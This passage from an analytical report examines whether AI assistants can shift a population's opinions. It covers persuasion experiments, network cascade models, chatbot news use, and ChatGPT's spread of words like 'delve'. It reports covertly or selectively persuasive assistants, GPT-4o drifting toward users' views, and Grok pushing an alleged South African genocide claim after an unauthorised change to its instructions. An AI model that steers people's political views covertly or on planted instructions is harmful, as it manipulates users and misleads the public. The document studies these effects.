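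This fading conflicts with the threshold rule, under which people who adopt B keep it for good. In reality, B would have to spread from persuaded users to their friends before many of those users changed back. Frequent conversations might renew the effect, but researchers have not shown this. In weekly surveys, Velez and colleagues found no clear build-up over eight weeks, although their participants rarely encountered the argument.

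### Whether warnings help

People are harder for an AI to persuade if they are warned how it might mislead them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans and warned some of them that developers or others can instruct a model to persuade and that the model may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in belief by 48 per cent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a longer exercise, about 15 minutes of role-playing a model's training, also lowered people's odds of being persuaded.

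Telling people only that a message comes from an AI, or that it is meant to persuade them, seems to do less. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling a policy message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 in the standard one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who checked the AI's claims would often have found them well supported, because it was arguing against conspiracy theories. A warning about selective information may have more effect on political questions, where each side can leave out facts that favour the other.

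### Assistants that write with people, and assistants that give way

Writing assistants can change their users' opinions as well as what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which shifted both the opinions that independent judges found in the posts and the writers' own answers in a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people using such an assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones on the screen. Jakesch and colleagues did not test whether the posts influenced readers.

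Users also influence the model during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, argue against participants' views on one of 50 controversial topics for at least ten minutes. A comparison group read a single opposing statement and could search the web. The study analyzed about 250 people. Those who talked to the chatbot changed their answers by 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than those who read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

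People in the comparison group changed their answers by 0.75 points on average, so participants' answers weren't fixed. But the measure counts movement in either direction, so it doesn't show how far the opposing arguments persuaded them.

The model's position moved much more than the users' did. When the researchers had the model rate its position after the conversation, it had shifted by 1.2 points, or by 1.5 if it had personal information about the user. The average gap between user and model shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mainly because the model moved toward the user's view. An assistant like this would start by favouring B and end up close to neutral with many users who hold A.

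### From users to the whole population

Suppose everyone in a population starts with A, and 40 per cent use an assistant that favours B. Before people talk to each other, the shift in the population is the share of people the assistant reaches multiplied by its average effect on them. An average shift of 1 point among users is therefore 0.4 points overall, and a shift of 21 points is 8.4 overall. The table applies this calculation to several cases, using effect sizes from different experiments to give a sense of scale.

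| What happens among users | Average shift among users | Shift in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Covert argument over eight weeks | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| Everyone has one open conversation | 21 points | 8.4 points |
| Only a tenth of users have one | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Everyone has one after a warning that cuts the effect by 48% | 10.9 points | 4.4 points |
| Everyone had one 5 to 10 months ago, and 15% of the effect remains | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |

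If these shifts were all people switching to B, the largest would be enough to start a cascade in some of the earlier models. With 20 contacts and an adoption threshold of 0.2, for example, B needed 3.7 per cent of the population at the start. All the shifts are well below the 25 per cent minority that overturned a convention in the experiment by Centola and colleagues. That minority also never wavered, unlike people who have just had one conversation.

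When opinion is already divided, the shift is smaller because only users who still hold A can move to B. If 55 per cent of both the population and the users hold A, an open conversation with every user would move 4.6 per cent of the population to B, leaving A with 50.4 per cent. With covert argument, A would lose its majority only if it started below about 50.2 per cent.

### Whether persuaded people persuade others

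No experiment appears to have measured whether people whom an assistant has persuaded go on to bring others round, as a cascade requires.

The closest design is in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. Of those whose chatbot consistently disagreed with them, 59 per cent changed their stated position, compared with 31 per cent of those with a balanced chatbot. But the person in the second conversation worked for the researchers and followed a script that moved gradually from disagreement towards consensus, so the experiment could not show whether participants persuaded anybody.

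Other evidence covers only parts of the process. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were more willing to share counterarguments when they thought an AI had written them. This doesn't show that they would actually share them or that their friends would agree. The participants in Gaubert and colleagues' mixed networks were not arguing for their own views.

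*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) follows how problem-solving strategies pass along a chain of people. It used 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation. Later players chose someone from an earlier generation to learn from. The same design could track an opinion, but people can see whether a problem-solving strategy works, and they have no such test for most moral views.

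The results for human persuaders give a rough idea of how well users could carry out the missing step of persuading other people. Ordinary people moved strangers by 4.7 points, about a third as far as the AI did, and a user who has learned about B from an assistant will probably remember only some of the facts it gave. At the lower end of Hackenburg and colleagues' range, about a quarter of opponents switched after talking to a human persuader. At that rate, each persuaded person would have to argue for B with at least four opponents, on average, for B to keep spreading. They would also have to do this without being paid, as those persuaders were, and before their own new opinion faded.

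In a direct test, an AI would argue with some randomly chosen members of a community, and researchers would then survey those members' friends. Airoldi and Christakis ran a similar experiment with health advice in Honduras.

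## Observations of real networks and of AI assistants in use

Most social networks have smaller hubs than the theorems about races assume, while the leading AI assistants have far more users than any person has contacts. But few people ask an assistant about the news in a given week, and the clearest evidence that a widely used assistant has changed a population's behaviour is a change in vocabulary rather than opinion.

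### Whether social networks are scale-free

The strongest results for hubs hold only when the degree exponent τ is between 2 and 3. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested how often real networks meet this condition. They fitted a power law to the best-connected nodes in 928 network data sets, checked whether the fit was plausible, and compared it with alternatives such as the log-normal distribution, which can also produce hubs but is not scale-free.

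Only 4 per cent of the data sets met the strictest standard. No social network met either of the two strictest standards, which both require τ to be between 2 and 3, and half showed no evidence of scale-free structure. Across all types of network, the log-normal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88 per cent of cases.

In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues had responded to an earlier version of the paper by arguing that real data are too noisy to follow an exact power law. They counted a network as scale-free if the tail of its degree distribution has a stable exponent, whatever the distribution's shape at lower degrees, and found that 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined met this definition. But the definition allows the exponent τ to be as high as 5. In a population of a billion, the largest hub would normally have about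 a million contacts if τ = 2.5 but only about a thousand if τ = 4, so a network can count as scale-free without having the hubs that the theorems need.

Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, also defended the idea, using a different test. They drew random subnetworks containing a quarter, half and three-quarters of each network's nodes. If a network is scale-free, the degree distributions at these sizes should fall on a single curve once rescaled. Half of the 185 networks passed at least the weaker version of this test, but 69 per cent of the 39 social networks failed it.

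The exponents are also uncertain. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's data. Each fit uses only nodes above some cut-off, and several nodes often have exactly the cut-off degree. In about 10 per cent of cases, the estimate of τ was above or below 3 depending on how many of these tied nodes the fit included. For a network of physicists who had co-written papers, τ was estimated at about 4 or about 7, depending on which cut-offs the search allowed. For an Enron email network, the estimate was about 2.5, so some communication networks may well have very large hubs.

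Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. One side asks whether the data from a finite network fit a power law, and the other asks what the network would approach if it kept growing in the same way. Holme also agrees that whether a distribution has a heavy tail matters far more than whether it is a power law. That seems right for a race that lasts only a few steps, because the outcome depends on how many people the best-placed person can reach and how fast the rival view is growing, both of which researchers can measure directly.

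### The largest hubs among friends

Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011), in *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, counted the friends of all 721 million people then active on Facebook. The median user had 99 friends and the average user about 190. Some had thousands, but Facebook allowed no more than 5,000. The researchers concluded that a strict power law did not describe the distribution. If Facebook had been a scale-free network with τ = 2.5, its largest hub would have had roughly 800,000 friends.

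Their data also allow a rough estimate of how far a hub's position could make up for a late start. A user with 100 friends had, on average, 27,500 different friends of friends. Suppose view A starts from such a user and view B starts from someone with 5,000 friends. Suppose also that everyone follows the first-arrival rule and passes their view to all their friends at each step.

| Steps since A started | A, from a user with 100 friends | B, from a user with 5,000 friends, no delay | B, from the same user, one step late |
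|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 5,001 | 1 |
| 2 | 27,600 | More than a million | 5,001 |

The entry of more than a million is an extrapolation from the researchers' finding that each additional friend brought about 355 more friends of friends. With no delay, B, which starts from the hub, is far ahead of A. With a delay of one step, B has less than a fifth as many holders as A, though it would probably still win a share of the population. So the best position a person could have on Facebook made up for less than one step of delay against a fairly typical rival. In the blockchain simulation, whose networks were much smaller and sparser, the largest hub could make up for about one step.

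Under the copying rule, a lone dissenter with 5,000 friends would have had about a 1 in 27 million chance of converting everyone on Facebook. That is 50 times the median user's chance but still negligible.

These figures cover mutual friendships only. A politician or newspaper can reach many more people through followers, who receive posts without sending any back.

### Followers and influence

A large following doesn't guarantee that people pass on what someone writes. *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010) ranked some 6 million active Twitter users by how many followers, retweets and mentions they had. Among the 1 per cent with the most followers, the rank correlation of followers with mentions was 0.31, and with retweets only 0.11. Only two accounts, those of the actor Ashton Kutcher and the rapper Puff Daddy, were in the top 20 on all three measures.

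The correlations are low partly because everyone in this group already had a large following, which leaves less variation to compare. Across all users the correlation with retweets was 0.55, but Cha and colleagues attribute much of that to the many accounts with few followers and no retweets. A retweet also shows only that someone passed on a message. People retweet things they disagree with, and may change their minds without retweeting anything.

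Many of a Twitter user's followers may also never read a given post. Counting the people who use an assistant is a weak way to measure its influence for a similar reason, because most of them may never ask it about the subject on which A and B differ.

### How many people ask assistants about the news

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products (quoted in IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). That is about one person in seven worldwide, and 240,000 times the number of contacts Facebook allowed a user to have. By OpenAI's count, people make about a fifth as many search-like queries on ChatGPT as on Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Fry. These include questions about health and finance that people would once have typed into a search engine.

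News is a much smaller part of this use. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report (2026) draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Ten per cent had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to the Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1 per cent called AI their main source of news. The growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, while Press Gazette notes that use for news was not rising in the UK and the US.

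How people use the chatbots matters as much as how many use them. Among those who get news from chatbots, 42 per cent reported asking follow-up questions, the most common use. Someone with a follow-up question has usually heard the story elsewhere, perhaps with an interpretation of it. Another 35 per cent, or about 3.5 per cent of the population, used chatbots to get the latest news. An assistant has the best chance of reaching these people before anyone else does.

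We can put this figure into the earlier example, in which each of 10,000 people has ten contacts and keeps the first view that reaches them. The middle column repeats the earlier results for an assistant that brings B to 60 per cent of people in one step.

| Delay of B | B's final share if the assistant reaches 60% | B's final share if it reaches 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 99% | 81% |
| Two steps | 90% | 31% |
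| Three steps | 35% | 2% |

An assistant with 350 users who ask in time can still win most of this population if it starts one step late, because A has only 11 holders at that point. If it starts two steps late, it usually loses. The last column is also biased towards the assistant, because it assumes that everyone who looks for news on a chatbot during a week does so in the same transmission step and that all the chatbots favour B.

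People who use chatbots for news are also unrepresentative of the population. The share was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. It was above average on the far left (16 per cent) and the far right (15 per cent), where people's views are probably harder to change. But people who follow the news closely may discuss it more with their friends, which would help B to spread once they had adopted it.

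### How far people trust the answers

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20 per cent of people said they trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trusted most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44 per cent trusted such news, compared with 17 per cent of those who do not. Using a chatbot may increase trust in it, but people who already trust chatbots are also more likely to use them, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

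We can't derive an influence weight from these answers, because a person can trust a chatbot to summarise an article correctly and still value a friend's opinion of the politician in the article more. The trust figures do suggest that an assistant's average weight across a whole population is much lower than its weight among users, because most people never ask it about the news and say they would not trust the answer.

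Users also check some of what they read. In the 27 markets where the survey asked, 9 per cent of people used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Chatbot news users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the news. An assistant that misrepresented its sources would therefore risk losing some of its influence, though users would find it harder to catch one that selected accurate facts in favour of B.

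### Several assistants instead of one hub

The market is also becoming more divided. ChatGPT received 55.7 per cent of worldwide web traffic to generative AI sites in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.2 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 11.5 per cent, according to figures from the analytics company Similarweb reported in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026). A year earlier, Gemini had 13.6 per cent and Claude 2.3 per cent. In mobile apps, ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time by the end of May, to 46.4 per cent.

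Traffic is an imperfect measure of reach. Similarweb leaves out mobile apps, including much of Gemini's use on Android phones, and Google's figure of a billion monthly users for the Gemini app leaves out the separate AI mode in its search engine. Many people also use more than one assistant.

The effect of this division depends on what the rivals say. Suppose everyone follows the majority rule, has 25 randomly chosen human contacts and uses exactly one assistant with an influence weight of 8. If ChatGPT's share of users equals its share of web traffic, repeated application of the rule gives these estimates:

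| What the assistants favour | B overtakes A if A starts below |
|---|---|
| All favour B | 71% |
| ChatGPT favours B and the others stay neutral | 64% |
| ChatGPT favours B and the others favour A | 61% |

Most of the loss comes from the other assistants not supporting B. Their opposition adds only a little to the loss, because many of their users have enough friends on A's side to keep A anyway. If two equally popular assistants took opposite sides, their effects would cancel out and the view with more holders at the start would normally win.

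Rival assistants may still behave like one hub on some subjects, because their developers train them on much of the same text. The models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested mostly edited posts in the same direction, whereas different companies' models diverged in the *Bayesian Belief Layer* simulations. Neither study compared what the assistants themselves tell people who ask about the same dispute. The assistants may well agree more on established facts than on moral questions.

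### Words that ChatGPT favoured

Vocabulary is a clearer test of whether an assistant can change a whole population, because researchers can count words in recordings made before and after its release. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve", much more often than people did. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 presentations from machine-learning conferences and found that words typical of language models had become more common in both abstracts and talks. This may not mean that people changed their own vocabulary, since authors may have had ChatGPT polish their abstracts and speakers may have read out scripts that it helped to write.

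Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, dealt with this problem by studying unscripted speech. They transcribed podcasts and used a classifier trained on human judgements to keep only spontaneous conversations, which left 824,634 episodes. For each word, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT did not favour and whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They took the gap in use between the word and its comparison after that date as their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

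In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent higher than the comparison figure 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was just over 30 per cent higher in education and business podcasts, only 9 per cent higher in a sample of podcasts on all subjects, and slightly lower in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

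The timing supports ChatGPT as the cause. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates, set early enough to exclude the period after the real launch, they found no similar acceleration. An experiment with 496 people showed that a chatbot can affect the words people say. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 3 per cent of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

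ChatGPT's influence on English vocabulary is in one respect the closest observed case to a view that starts late but is spread by a very large hub. English speakers had settled habits long before ChatGPT arrived, and for about 18 months most of its users talked to a single model with the same preferences. Words that ChatGPT avoided showed no decline matching the rise of its favourites, so people seem to have added the new words without dropping old ones. This resembles the models in which people can hold both views. Adding words is also an easier change than abandoning a moral belief.

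The podcasts also do not show how the words reached the speakers. People may have picked up "delve" from their own conversations with ChatGPT, from emails and articles it had helped to write, or from other people who had started saying it. Only the last would be evidence of a cascade. Yakura and colleagues illustrate a cascade with a version of the copying rule, in which a committed hub spreads a word to people who have no contact with the hub, but the podcast data do not establish that people copied one another in this way.

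Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By early 2026 it was 15 per cent below the comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in the sample of all subjects. Under plain copying, a word would on average stop spreading once its committed source stopped using it, but it would have no tendency to drop below its original level. The fall therefore suggests that people began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI. Newer OpenAI models also used it much less, and a more capable model became free to use at about the time of the peak, so the data cannot show how much each change contributed. Use of other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed at its higher level.

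If people similarly came to see a political view as the one chatbots favour, some might turn against it for that reason. An assistant could then do its view more harm than good, which none of the four basic rules allows for.

### When Grok brought up South Africa

On 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began telling users of X about an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa when they asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The replies stopped within about a day.

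The episode shows how quickly an assistant's message can change for everyone who uses it. No human hub could raise the same subject in thousands of separate conversations within hours. A deliberate change could also be much harder to notice, as the audit of X's "Explain this post" feature suggests.

But people recorded only Grok's own output, and no study appears to have measured whether the replies changed what anyone thought about South Africa. The claim reached many people who had never asked Grok about it, because users shared screenshots and newspapers covered the story. They mostly presented it as an example of a malfunctioning chatbot, which makes people aware of a claim without making them believe it.

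Grok's effect on opinion would have been hard to measure afterwards. Two days before the episode, the first group of white South Africans granted refugee status by the United States arrived in the country. A week after the episode, President Trump confronted South Africa's president with similar allegations at the White House. Any change in opinion that month could have come from these events, the coverage of them or Grok.

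### Why opinions are harder to trace than words

Yakura and colleagues could compare the words ChatGPT favoured with thousands of words it did not. A similar method might work for opinions, comparing survey questions on which assistants lean one way with questions on which they are neutral. But surveys repeat far fewer questions than a language has words, and a war or an election can change the answers to one question without affecting the others.

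Comparing people who use assistants with people who don't would not isolate the assistants' effect either. Users are younger and more interested in news, so their opinions would probably change differently even if the assistants had no effect. Comparing countries has a similar problem, because no large country resembles its neighbours in everything except the use of assistants.

It is also harder to observe how people use an assistant than who follows a politician on X, because conversations with assistants are usually private. Researchers usually cannot see who asked about immigration, what the assistant answered or whether the user repeated the answer to a friend. The Reuters Institute has to rely on what people remember and are willing to report. Grok's replies on X are public, but they are probably a poor guide to what people ask in private.

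The likely effects are also small compared with the errors in ordinary polls. If the 10 per cent of people who use chatbots for news each had one openly persuasive conversation as effective as the one in the basic-income experiment, support for B would rise by 2.1 percentage points overall. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need to survey about 9,000 people before and another 9,000 after. If only 15 per cent of the effect remained some months later, they would need about 400,000 each time. Even then, they could not tell whether the assistants or the news had caused the change.

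A gradual release would help separate the two. If a developer first gave a new version with a different leaning to a random half of its users, both halves would be exposed to the same news, and surveys could compare their opinions. Surveying the friends of each half would show whether the change spread beyond the users. Outside researchers could not do this alone, because only the developer knows which users have which version.
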